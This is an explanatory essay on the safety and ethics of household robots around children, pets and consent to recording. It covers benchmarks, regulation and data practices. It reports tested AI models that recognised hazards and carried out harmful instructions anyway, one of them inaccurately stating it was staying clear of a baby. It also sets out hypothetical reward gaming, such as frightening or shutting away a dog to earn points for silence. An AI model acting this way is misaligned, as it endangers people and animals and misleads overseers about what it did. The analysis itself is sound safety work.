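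A shield also protects only against dangers that someone has represented in it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm follows the rule to stay clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. They also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out its own no-go areas from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing the boundary, and none came from crossing a correct boundary.

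Even stopping can be dangerous. If a robot's shield makes it freeze while it is holding a full cup of tea over a child, the child is still at risk until the robot moves the cup away and puts it down. Tsai and colleagues argue that protection has to last until the robot has made the scene safe, even if the task ends or someone gives a new order.

Exploration is harder to make safe than a finished policy. Bharadhwaj (2021) reviewed the field in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* and found that methods without strong assumptions about the world typically met their safety limits only once training had settled, or still failed some of the time during training. Some newer methods seek out actions whose danger is uncertain. One that Tetteh and Fleming test subtracts its uncertainty from its estimate of an action's danger while it collects data, so it favors actions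 that might turn out to be harmless. This is a sensible way to learn in a simulator, but a robot near a child should add the uncertainty instead.

The simplest limit on exploration is to rule it out around children. RECAP doesn't require the robot to experiment in a family's kitchen, so the maker wouldn't give up much.

### How much testing would show that a robot is safe

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these mistakes hurt nobody, but parents want to know about the rare ones that do, and there is a statistical minimum to how much testing that requires.

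Take encounters with a crawling child, and let p be the true chance of injury in each. The chance of getting through n encounters without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 encounters without an injury, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million injury-free encounters, or about 4.7 million encounters if one injury occurs.

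If one movement in 10,000 is such an encounter, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day averages one encounter a day, so the maker needs 3 million robot-days to record 3 million encounters. A hundred test robots would need 82 years to do this. Ten thousand robots in customers' homes would need only 300 days, but the customers' children would be test subjects.

The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. If the maker retrains it every month, ten thousand robots would collect 300,000 encounters with each version, enough to show an injury rate below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the fleet would injure a child every ten days on average. Evidence about the previous version is still relevant because the new one will behave much like it, but there is no agreed way to decide how much weight to give it. Retraining can also make a robot worse, as it did at first in RECAP's box-assembly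 test.

Real encounters are also not independent, because a robot in one home may meet the same child in the same hallway hundreds of times. That gives less evidence about safety than meeting hundreds of different children. Counting near misses would give faster results than counting injuries because near misses are more common, but the maker would have to know how often a near miss becomes an injury.

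Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors watch a robot before it goes on sale, mark each stretch of behavior as acceptable or not, and give buyers a sheet with the results for each task. Parents could learn from the sheet, for example, that the robot handles cups worse than towels. The audit could not detect a one-in-a-million injury, and auditors would need to repeat it after every update.

Physical limits are the best way around this problem. If the arm is light and the motors cannot push harder than a child can safely bear, engineers can measure the worst possible blow in a laboratory in an afternoon. That measurement stays valid after retraining as long as the policy cannot override the limit. These limits do not stop a robot from gently handing a child something dangerous, such as hot tea or a bottle of pills.

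### Tests with simulated hazards

To avoid those dangers, the robot has to understand what it is looking at. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous and 12 safe tabletop scenes in a simulator. The hazards come from safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and include fire, heat, collisions, electricity, poisoning and damage to property. Each hazardous scene has an instruction that can't be carried out safely, such as putting a tissue box on a lit stove, so the right response is to refuse. Some of these instructions sound ordinary, and others are openly harmful. The safe scenes are there to identify models that refuse everything or can't do the task at all.

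The team ran eight VLAs and twelve general-purpose models that read images and control the robot through commands such as "pick" and "place". The general-purpose models also answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether each instruction was risky.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
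| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | not asked | 0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5 after further training (VLA) | not asked | 0% | 34.6% |

In the remaining runs, the model failed for another reason, such as dropping the object. Most of the general-purpose models identified the danger when asked about it and then went ahead anyway. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in the notes it wrote as it worked. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the average harm rate across the twelve models from 37.4% to 30.4%.

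Poisoning was the worst category and matters most for a robot that tidies. The models refused only 6.7% of these tasks and caused harm in 61.1%. A typical task, putting a closed medicine bottle within reach of a baby, looks like ordinary tidying. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes placed the medicine beside the baby while its output stated that it was "staying clear of the baby".

The VLAs almost never refused, and those without extra training did little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained three of the models on harmless examples of the same actions, the models completed more of the safe scenes and caused more harm in the dangerous ones. These models learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning that rewards finishing a task could well have the same effect. Under RECAP's scoring, a robot that declined to move the pills would run out of time and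 count as a failure.

LBJ-Bench can't show what happens when a child walks in halfway through a task, because every hazard is in view from the start and each scene begins the same way. The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot reached a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box on a burner.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model monitoring video of a robot can warn of danger in time. Each of its 438 videos, some from a simulator and some made by a video generator, shows a hazard developing in a home. Annotators marked when the danger became visible and when it became unavoidable. A warning gets full marks only if it comes at least 200 milliseconds before the second point. The models often missed the object that mattered or got the timing wrong.

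Pu and colleagues built a better monitor by pairing a small, fast model with a large, slow one that examines doubtful cases. But in calm conditions it processes only one frame per second, and a toddler can take several steps between frames. All 438 videos in the benchmark contain a hazard, so it can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a robot that was operating safely. The judgments were hard for people too, and annotators disagreed enough on 238 of the videos that the team had to label them again.

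Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test judgment but not action. According to Chang and colleagues, the original version bases its questions on hospital injury reports and grades written answers. Pu and colleagues describe a second version that adds video but consider it too general for household robots. Injury reports are a good source of dangers that designers would not think of. But given the LBJ-Bench results, a robot's high score on written questions is weak evidence that its actions will match its answers.

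### When a three-year-old gives the orders

A three-year-old will start giving a robot orders as soon as she finds out that it follows them. According to Tsai and colleagues, a robot has to check separately whether the speaker has the authority to give a command and whether carrying it out is physically safe. The child's orders need both checks, and a parent's orders still need the safety check because a parent who has the authority to give a command can ask for something unsafe.

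A workable rule is that the robot does what a child asks if the result is easy to undo and harmless even if she misuses it. It can fetch her teddy bear or put the blocks back in the box. It should refuse to bring scissors or medicine, run a bath, open the front door or lift her up. If a request is safe but up to her parents, such as biscuits before dinner, the robot can ask one of them.

The robot should obey "stop" from anyone, even if it restricts who can give it other commands. This includes a child who is only playing, because stopping needlessly wastes a few seconds, while ignoring a real request could injure someone. If the robot is carrying something hot or heavy, it should put that down before stopping.

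A three-year-old may ask for "the red one" and mean the cough syrup, which makes it harder for a robot to recognize a dangerous request. Chang and colleagues tested similarly vague requests by replacing the names of hazardous objects with a color, a position or a vague noun. The three strongest models still refused at least 92% of the scenes they had refused before, but GPT-6 Luna refused 36% and Kimi K3 17%. Cheaper models like these two are more likely to end up in household robots, so a robot should have to identify an object for itself before handing it to a child.

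The robot also has to know who is speaking. When it is unsure, it should treat the speaker as the child, because handing the child the scissors is worse than making her mother repeat a request or confirm it on her phone. The fifteen-year-old will find this annoying, and the parents could reasonably give him more authority over his own things than over anything that concerns his sister.

Refusing a child's request doesn't always end the danger. A child who cannot get the syrup from the robot may climb onto a chair to reach it. A babysitter would notice and distract her, and the robot should at least call an adult. Its training would have to count this call as a success, or the robot will learn to earn its reward by handing over the bottle.

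### The rules before sale

The main international standard is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014) published for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots for users of any age or capability and requires makers to remove hazards or reduce risks to an acceptable level. Tsai and colleagues note that it extends to reasonably foreseeable use, which in a family home surely includes a child hanging from the robot's arm. In June 2026, ISO listed a revised edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The revision covers service robots more broadly and adds material on physical contact with people.

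The usual emergency stop cuts a robot's power, but a humanoid that has to balance will then fall over, possibly onto the child the stop was meant to protect. Most earlier household robots did not have this problem. A separate standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only to industrial sites that keep the public out, and for household robots ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. If 1X delivers NEO on schedule, walking robots will reach families before even the industrial standard is finished. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

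The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes learning after deployment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine is meant to change after sale, and an outside body must assess learning systems that perform safety functions. The second requirement might not apply to a robot that uses a learned policy only for tidying and has a conventional emergency stop. The regulation also leaves many domestic appliances to other product laws, so its effect on household robots depends partly on how regulators classify them.

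The EU's AI Act was going to add stricter duties on matters such as training data and quality management, but lawmakers changed this in 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the same change removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

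Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, write about forklifts, but the gap they describe would also affect the family and their cleaner. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but only one had been published by October 2026. For a robot sold as machinery in 2027, much of the protection against a badly trained policy will depend on the manufacturer's choices.

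### Injury records, and homes without robots

Injury records can't yet show how dangerous these robots are. Rachman and colleagues report that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids for all purposes in 2024 and are projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026, and few of those are in private homes. The American injury database that Pu and colleagues used to find hazards draws on about 100 hospitals, so it could easily miss a handful of cases. It also doesn't record how often people encounter robots without being injured. A few thousand robot-days without an injury would provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million risk.

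The one public warning from inside the industry came in a lawsuit that Figure's former head of product safety filed against the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit does not establish how much force the robots can exert, but that is easy to measure, and the company could answer this part of the complaint by publishing the measurements.

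Defenders of household robots can reply that people also get hurt in homes without them. Parents spill tea on toddlers and leave pills on bedside tables, and a grandmother can trip over toys that a robot would have picked up. This is a good argument against demanding zero risk. If a robot injured children less often than a tired parent doing the same chores, keeping it out of the home would lead to more injuries.

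But the argument depends on numbers that makers do not have. The right comparison would count the hazards created and removed by the robot and by whoever would otherwise do the chore. It would also have to account for parents, who may watch the child less closely when they think the robot is careful. Unlike a parent's lapse, which happens in one home, a bad update can put the same mistake into 10,000 homes overnight.

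The household can also easily avoid most of the risk by having the robot tidy while the three-year-old is at nursery or asleep. If that cuts her encounters with the moving robot from one a day to one a month, her risk of being struck falls about thirtyfold without any change to the robot's policy. Scheduling doesn't protect her from things the robot leaves behind. Pills that it puts on the coffee table at noon are still there when she comes home at four, so the parents should keep medicines in a locked cupboard that the robot can't open.

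## Pets and other animals

Running the robot while the three-year-old is at nursery protects her, but it leaves the dog at home with a moving machine that nobody can explain to it. The people who build and use the robot have duties to the dog, because a robot cannot owe the dog anything in the ordinary sense. They have to decide how much the dog's fear or pain should count in training, separately from how much it bothers the parents.

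### Property, suffering and dependence

On one view, an animal is property, so hurting a dog wrongs only the family who love it and pay its vet. Designers who took this view would set the robot's penalty for hurting the dog to match the family's loss. The robot would receive no penalty for frightening the dog if nobody noticed, or for injuring a hedgehog, which has no owner. It is hard to explain on this view why owners may not mistreat their own animals. Swiss law, for example, forbids anyone to cause an animal unjustified pain, suffering or harm, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026).

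The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters is whether an animal can suffer. If he was right, the reward should include a penalty for the dog's distress even when the family is out, and a hedgehog's pain should count too. As with the vase, if the penalty is too small, the robot could still cause suffering to finish faster. Designers who find this unacceptable can set a limit on distress instead, as safe RL does for injuries to people.

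The philosopher Clare Palmer argued in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) that people owe help to animals they have made dependent on them, which they don't generally owe to wild ones. The dog can't get water, go outside or find company unless somebody arranges it. The hedgehog finds its own food, so the family's main duty is to avoid running it over. If the parents leave part of the dog's care to the robot, penalizing the robot for harm is not enough, because it could stay in its charging dock all day and incur no penalties even if the dog had no water.

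A family can accept both Bentham's view and Palmer's, and either one rules out treating the dog as one more breakable object.

### Cat Royale

The art project *Cat Royale* is the closest thing to a test of a robot that learns from pets. The British artists' group Blast Theory and researchers built a room around a robot arm and put three cats in it, a parent and two offspring, for six hours a day over twelve days. The arm offered them more than 500 activities, such as dangling feathers and handing out treats, as Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024) report in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*.

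People programmed the arm's movements, and the software learned which game to offer which cat. At first it chose games at random, and later it favored those that had scored well. After every game, the artists scored the cat's participation from 0 (no interest, or retreating) to 5 (playing enthusiastically).

A specialist in cat behavior separately rated each cat's stress every 15 minutes, from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified), using signs such as ears, pupils, tail and voice. The arm moved only while an operator held down a button. It could lift only half a kilogram and, according to *Tangles* (2025), moved at 25 centimeters a second. The cats had high walkways and dens that the arm could not reach.

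The artists rejected 226 of the software's proposals. Some were repetitive or would have jammed the arm, but others would have given a cat too many treats. The participation score did not include diet, so a person had to consider it. The team called the score "happiness", but it was a poor measure of that, because a cat dozing contentedly on a walkway would get a zero. Rejecting a game also meant that the software learned less about it.

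No cat had to leave the project because of stress or injury. The cats waited at the door to be let in and came down from their perches to play. This is encouraging, but Schneiders and colleagues did not formally evaluate how well the play worked, and they doubt that the project would transfer directly to homes. A family's robot would have no cat specialist watching it and no operator ready to stop it.

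### How dogs react to robots

Most of the evidence on dogs comes from other kinds of robot. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (Zhang and Smith, 2026) cites a survey covering 212 dogs that had met delivery robots on the street. About 17% reacted badly the first time, for example by barking intensely or retreating, and some stayed afraid.

Zhang and Smith then tested a way of making a robot less threatening. Dogs often approach each other in a curve to show that they mean no harm, so the team sent a small wheeled robot past a dog in her home, either in a straight line or curving away from her. The dog, an eleven-month-old shepherd mix, was already nervous of delivery robots.

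| Pass | Path | What the dog did | Time until she took a treat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Straight | Stared, froze, moved away, then followed the robot | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Curved | Stared, froze, ran away | 37 seconds |
| 3 | Straight | Stared | 12 seconds |
| 4 | Curved | Stared, froze, moved away | 22 seconds |
| 5 | Straight | Stared briefly | None |
| 6 | Curved | Stared briefly | None |

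The curved path made things worse. The robot could not steer smoothly, so it drove the curve in straight segments, stopping to turn between them, and Zhang and Smith suspect that the jerky movement frightened the dog. The curved passes also lasted about two seconds longer. The experiment can't establish whether curves help, because it involved one dog and relied on notes taken on the spot, but it does show that a movement based on good research into dogs can still frighten one.

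By the robot's third pass on each path, the dog had grown used to it. An update that changes how the robot moves might undo that, and the parents can't explain the change to the dog as they can to the grandmother. Gergely, Petró and colleagues (2013) found in *What Are You or Who Are You?* that dogs behaved differently toward a robot that responded to them than toward one that moved mechanically.

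### A silent dog may be a frightened one

The dog in Zhang and Smith's experiment did not bark or whine on any of the six passes. A robot rewarded for the dog's silence would have scored as well when she ran away as when she barely looked up. Rewarding it for her stillness would be no better, because frightened dogs often freeze. Zhang and Smith cite a study in which anxious dogs moved less around a robot.

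If the maker gives the robot one point for every minute the dog doesn't bark, the robot could earn points by closing the curtains so that the dog can't see passers-by. It could earn just as many by driving at the dog until it hides under a bed, or by shutting it in a bathroom where the robot's microphones can't pick up the barking. The robot can learn to frighten the dog without any concept of fear, because it earns a point whenever a quiet minute follows.

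Other measures also have flaws. A robot rewarded when the dog accepts food, which Zhang and Smith used as a sign of recovery, could learn to hand out biscuits. The owner's opinion is also unreliable. *Stress-Related Behaviors in Companion Dogs Exposed to Common Household Noises* examined online videos of dogs reacting to such noises. People showed amusement in 45.6% of the videos and concern in only 17.5%. In 22.8%, somebody was provoking the dog on purpose. People who post such videos are not typical owners, but a maker that trained its robots on customers' reactions could end up rewarding the robots for scaring dogs.

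*Cat Royale* handled this better because someone other than the artists who scored the games rated the cats' stress, and the software did not optimize for that rating. A household robot could likewise stop when a dog freezes or flees, without being rewarded when the dog is calm. It could still avoid detecting those signs by keeping the dog out of sight, so it should record the dog's stress as unknown when it can't see the dog. Someone who understands dogs would also need to check recordings occasionally, and the maker should not use the results in the reward.

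### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

Robot mowers are much simpler than the family's robot, but they are already widely used around animals that their designers gave little thought to. Hedgehogs feed at dusk and at night, when owners often run these quiet machines. A hedgehog that meets a mower tends to roll up instead of fleeing.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 18 mower models on dead hedgehogs in 2021. Every model had to touch the animal to detect it, and none detected the youngest ones. The damage varied a lot between models, and some caused none. The city of Augsburg (2026) cites the experiment in its order banning night mowing. According to the city, the blades mutilate live animals, which often die of their injuries, usually after prolonged suffering.

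Augsburg's ban on robot mowing at night took effect in August 2026. It runs from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise, with fines of up to 50,000 euros. Other German authorities have similar bans, including the city of Bayreuth (2025) and the district of Kassel, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026). Munich officials advised against a city ban because they doubted its legal basis, and suggested pressing for a national one, according to a council paper on München Transparent. *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026), in the legal magazine PUBLICUS, argues that robot mowing already breaks German law, during the day as well as at night.

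The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes a ban, but the canton's parliament has not voted yet. According to Tierwelt, the government argues that injuring a hedgehog is already a crime, and that punishing actual harm is better than punishing behavior that is merely risky. The government also has too few staff to enforce a ban, and it considers the lack of natural gardens a bigger threat to the hedgehog population.

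Augsburg has good answers to two of these points. Injured hedgehogs crawl away and scavengers eat the dead ones, so a law that applies only once a body is found will rarely catch anyone. German species protection law also covers each individual animal, so worse threats to the population don't excuse killing one. Since owners can still mow by day, the ban is a small burden on them. It remains difficult to enforce.

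Hedgehogs hit by robotic mowers are rarely found, so a mower trained on reported injuries would have almost none in its data. It would learn that driving over hedgehogs carries almost no penalty.

Augsburg exempts any mower whose owner can show that it poses no danger to these animals. That gives makers a reason to improve detection, but a motion before the Karlsruhe city council (2025) noted that no standard for harmless mowers existed. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes a model with infrared animal detection, shown in September 2026. The demonstration was on artificial grass, so it doesn't show how the mower responds to a hedgehog.

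### Laundry, a closed door and a chase

The family's dog has settled on a pile of clean washing and growls when the robot's gripper comes near. Suppose, as with the vase, that the robot earns 10 points for the job and loses 0.1 for each second it takes. It loses 30 points if it waits five minutes for the dog to leave, but only 1 if it drives at the dog, which takes ten seconds. Unless the reward also penalizes frightening the dog, training will favor driving at it. Driving at the dog could also make it guard more fiercely next time, when the three-year-old might be the one reaching for a sock. A biscuit would move the dog today but teach it that lying on washing earns biscuits. The robot should leave the laundry and tell a parent, and its training should count that as a success.

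A parent leaving for work tells the robot to shut the dog in the utility room for ten hours. The dog would have no chance to relieve itself outside, and no more water if it knocked over its bowl. The robot should obey if the dog is only property, but not if the dog's welfare counts. In that case it should refuse unless someone has arranged to let the dog out, and it could offer to do that itself at noon. The robot could reasonably close the door for an hour while a plumber works. A parent may resent being refused and can still close the door by hand, but the refusal at least makes them think about it. Speaking to the dog through the robot is a doubtful substitute for company. Zhang and Smith cite a study in which remote pet-monitoring devices increased signs of distress even in dogs that had never minded being alone.

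Suppose the family looks after a neighbor's cat for a week. Cats play by hunting, so they need something that flees, and a robot that froze whenever an animal came within a meter would end every game. In *Cat Royale*, the toy on the string fled while the arm stayed slow and weak. The family's robot can play the same way, as long as it never chases the cat. The cat also needs to catch something. Schneiders and colleagues cite a warning that digital games may harm a cat's welfare if they trigger hunting behavior without a real catch. On the tenth day, one of their cats, Clover, pulled so hard on a toy bird that a joint in the arm gave way, and she eventually dragged the bird off. A robot rewarded for putting its toys back would get no reward for that game, even though Clover's hunt succeeded.

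### What an owner's permission can settle

Researchers who study animals and technology distinguish mediated consent, which a guardian gives on the animal's behalf, from contingent consent, which the animal gives or withholds by joining in or staying away (Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024, *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space*). In *Cat Royale*, the cats' owner agreed to the project and stayed nearby for 17 days, and the cats could retreat to their perches at any time.

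Neither a pet's own agreement nor its owner's consent is enough alone. A cat can't judge how many treats are good for it, and a dog can't know that an update next month will change how the robot moves. Owners can weigh these things, but they may not notice how much the robot frightens their pet. The pet must also be able to stay away from the robot, because a dog shut in a room with it hasn't agreed to anything by remaining there.

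The parents can decide whether the robot works around the dog and which games it may try. They can also overrule the dog for its own good, as when they take it to the vet. But a tidy floor mainly benefits the parents, so if the dog keeps running from the robot, their permission doesn't justify letting the robot continue to work around it.

Benford and colleagues describe a proposed principle that research should benefit the animals taking part. A robot practicing how to move more gently around the household's dog could meet this principle, but one trying out new ways to grip a mug beside a nervous dog would not. A hedgehog in the garden has no owner to ask, so its protection depends on how makers design their robots and on public rules such as Augsburg's.

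## Consent to being watched, learned from and practised on

The dog can only show what it thinks of the robot by staying or leaving. The parents can ask most of the people in the house for permission, but someone who says yes once may be agreeing to five different things.

A person who agrees to the robot's presence accepts that it may get in the way or bump into them. Recording goes further, because a robot could steer by its camera images without keeping them for more than a second. If a remote operator watches through the camera, a stranger sees the kitchen while the family eats. Recordings that the maker uses for training can shape what robots do in other homes for years. Anyone near a robot that is still practising may suffer from its mistakes.

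A home robot may watch people, learn from them and practise on them, and people can reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. A guest may be glad to have the robot bring her a drink but not want to appear in its training data. A grandmother might not mind the cameras until she learns that a man in another city is watching her look for her glasses.

### Tau Robotics, a cleaning paid for partly with footage

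Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in late July 2026. It had eight robots, used most of them for development, and took customers by invitation only, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. It charged 30 dollars for an hour with one robot. By November Tau had done a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging 60 dollars for a weekly visit from two robots or 100 dollars for a single visit, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

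A human operator and an AI system control each robot together. The operator works off site and sees the home through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. The microphones are off, so the operator can talk to the customer but can't hear a reply. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robots would first learn to imitate human performance and then exceed it. He expected to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

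The low price depends on the recordings. Tau trains its AI on the video, along with depth measurements and every movement the operator makes, and tells customers that there is "no separate, sanitized copy". It does not blur faces, and it keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) points out that Tau's terms also give it a perpetual, worldwide license to the footage, which continues after the account is closed.

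Only one operator normally watches the live video, but supervisors, engineers and outside contractors may also have access to footage. Tau promises not to sell it or run it through facial recognition. The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can put any other room or object off limits.

| What the customer agrees to | Tau's arrangement | Can the customer refuse and still get a cleaning? |
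| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | An adult stays home throughout, and anyone there can stop the visit | No, and stopping early may forfeit the fee |
| Recording | Cameras run for the whole visit | Only by excluding rooms or objects |
| Remote operator | One person helps control the robot and watches live | No |
| Training | Unblurred footage trains Tau's models | Only by asking for deletion afterward |
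| Practice | Tau is still finding out what the robot can do | No |

Tau is unusually open about this, and customers who read its website know what they are giving up in exchange for the robot. Tau is also right to exclude bedrooms by default, because this protects the privacy of customers who never change the settings. But it also keeps those customers' footage from other rooms forever.

Before the robot visit described in MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), the reporter put away mail and taped printer paper over photos of herself. Afterward she wondered if she had been paranoid. She probably hadn't been, since Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that robots' cameras might capture things like receipts and bills. She could prepare because she knew when the robots were coming, but a family with its own robot would have to do this every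 day.

Koch told MarketWatch that many people "don't have any privacy concerns", while many others would never want a camera in the house. People who book a visit have presumably decided that the bargain suits them, and a discount doesn't invalidate their consent. The footage is valuable to robotics companies, which now spend more than 100 million dollars a year on real-world training data, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The problem is that the person who gets the cheap cleaning can sell footage of everyone else who is home.

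### Invited and uninvited viewers

The first buyers of 1X's NEO have to accept remote operation by company employees, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," 1X's chief executive explained. According to TechSpot's *The first consumer humanoid robot is here*, owners decide when an operator may take over and what they may do, and rings on the robot's ears change color during remote control.

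These controls are useful for the owner, but a dinner guest doesn't know what the colors mean, and the grandmother may forget. It would be better if operators also introduced themselves aloud when they took over. Sandoval, a robotics researcher in Sydney, notes that 1X has announced an update meant to reduce human involvement. That would cut down on live viewing, but the company could go on recording and training as before.

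Recordings can also reach people whom nobody in the home expected to see them. In 2020 iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, was sending images from test homes to Scale AI, which hires people to label pictures for AI training. Labelers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review made this public in December 2022. Its follow-up article, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), draws on interviews with some of the nearly a dozen testers who had since come forward.

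All the testers had signed agreements. The main one, about 1,300 words long, covered video and its use in machine learning, but did not explain that people would look through the images and label what was in them. One tester, an engineer who had tried out more than 50 products, expected some human review but not nearly so much. iRobot said that its agreement encouraged testers to clear the robot's path of anything sensitive, "including children".

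The images came from testers and employees, not ordinary customers. Most robot vacuum companies told MIT Technology Review at the time that they did not train on customer data, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Tau and 1X now openly ask for customer data to train on, so similar images could come from any customer's home.

Hackers can get in as well. In February 2026 an engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, tried to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller and found that the company's servers gave him owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had access to live video, microphones and maps. He reported the flaw instead of using it, and DJI says it has fixed it, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. In October Azdoufal found he could read 13 million conversations from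 what appeared to be another company's whole active fleet, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

An intruder who hacks a humanoid robot might do more than watch. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a security researcher took full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid over Bluetooth without a password.

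A consent form can't list everyone who might steal a robot's recordings. The maker can still tell customers what the robot never stores or sends, and so what can't be stolen from it.

### Agreeing to a policy that does not exist yet

Ethicists usually set five conditions for valid consent. The person must know what they are agreeing to (informed), be free to refuse (voluntary) and be able to understand and weigh the choice (competent). The agreement must also cover particular things (specific), and the person must be able to take it back (revocable). Each condition is harder to meet when a robot keeps learning after it is deployed.

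The maker can't tell a family exactly what it is consenting to, because the policy that will run in the family's robot next spring doesn't exist yet. Koch told CBS News that Tau was still pushing its robots and that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are".

A family can give informed consent to a learning robot without knowing exactly how it will behave. Patients in a drug trial agree without knowing whether the drug works, but doctors tell them what the procedure is, what risks are known and who will stop the trial if it goes badly. A robot's maker could similarly tell the family what will stay fixed: how hard the arm can push, which rooms the robot enters and what it may practise around people. The family would be consenting to these limits rather than to specific behavior, and the maker would have to ask again before going beyond any of them. This works only for limits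 that survive retraining, such as those built into the motors.

Boundaries also help make consent specific. Tau is considering other work for its robots, such as home health care and mold removal, according to Newsroom America. Footage of a customer's living room, recorded during a cleaning, might one day help train a robot that lifts patients. Some customers would welcome this and others would object, but under a perpetual license they may never find out that their footage was used this way.

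Consent can become less voluntary after the sale. Before buying a 20,000-dollar robot, the parents can refuse the terms and keep their money. If the maker changes the terms a year later and the robot stops improving or loses functions unless they accept, refusing is much harder because they have already paid for it. A maker that wanted consent to be voluntary would keep the old version working for people who refused the new terms.

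Even skilled adults struggle to understand what they are consenting to. One Roomba tester, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would tag his videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he added that he was "not an average internet user". If only someone like him can follow a consent form, most customers will not know what they are agreeing to, however capable they are.

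### Six people and a guest

Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a privacy group, told MIT Technology Review that the Roomba agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". Moxie, a robot made for children, raises the same problem. According to its *Children's Privacy Statement*, Moxie starts working once a parent consents through an app, and may then record anyone in range, including people who never accepted the maker's terms.

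The three-year-old can't consent, so her parents decide for her, and they are supposed to do so in her interest. The robot has to see her to avoid hitting her, so they can reasonably let its cameras follow her. They can also reasonably refuse to let the maker keep her unblurred face indefinitely, because she gains almost nothing from that and they would be trading her privacy for a better or cheaper robot. As for practice, Goldberg told CBS News, "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby."

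A fifteen-year-old can understand most of what his parents agreed to when they got the robot, and he may mind it more than they do. He brings friends home, argues with his parents, and wouldn't want a remote operator to see him in a towel. His parents can decide that the robot cleans the hall, but they should let him keep it out of his room and should tell him before an operator connects.

The grandmother may still be able to make some decisions herself. People with mild dementia can often decide about things in front of them, such as whether a robot may come into their room, even when they can't follow how footage trains a model. The parents should ask her about these immediate choices more than once and at a good time of day. If she agrees in the morning but sends the robot away in the afternoon, her earlier agreement shouldn't be used to overrule her.

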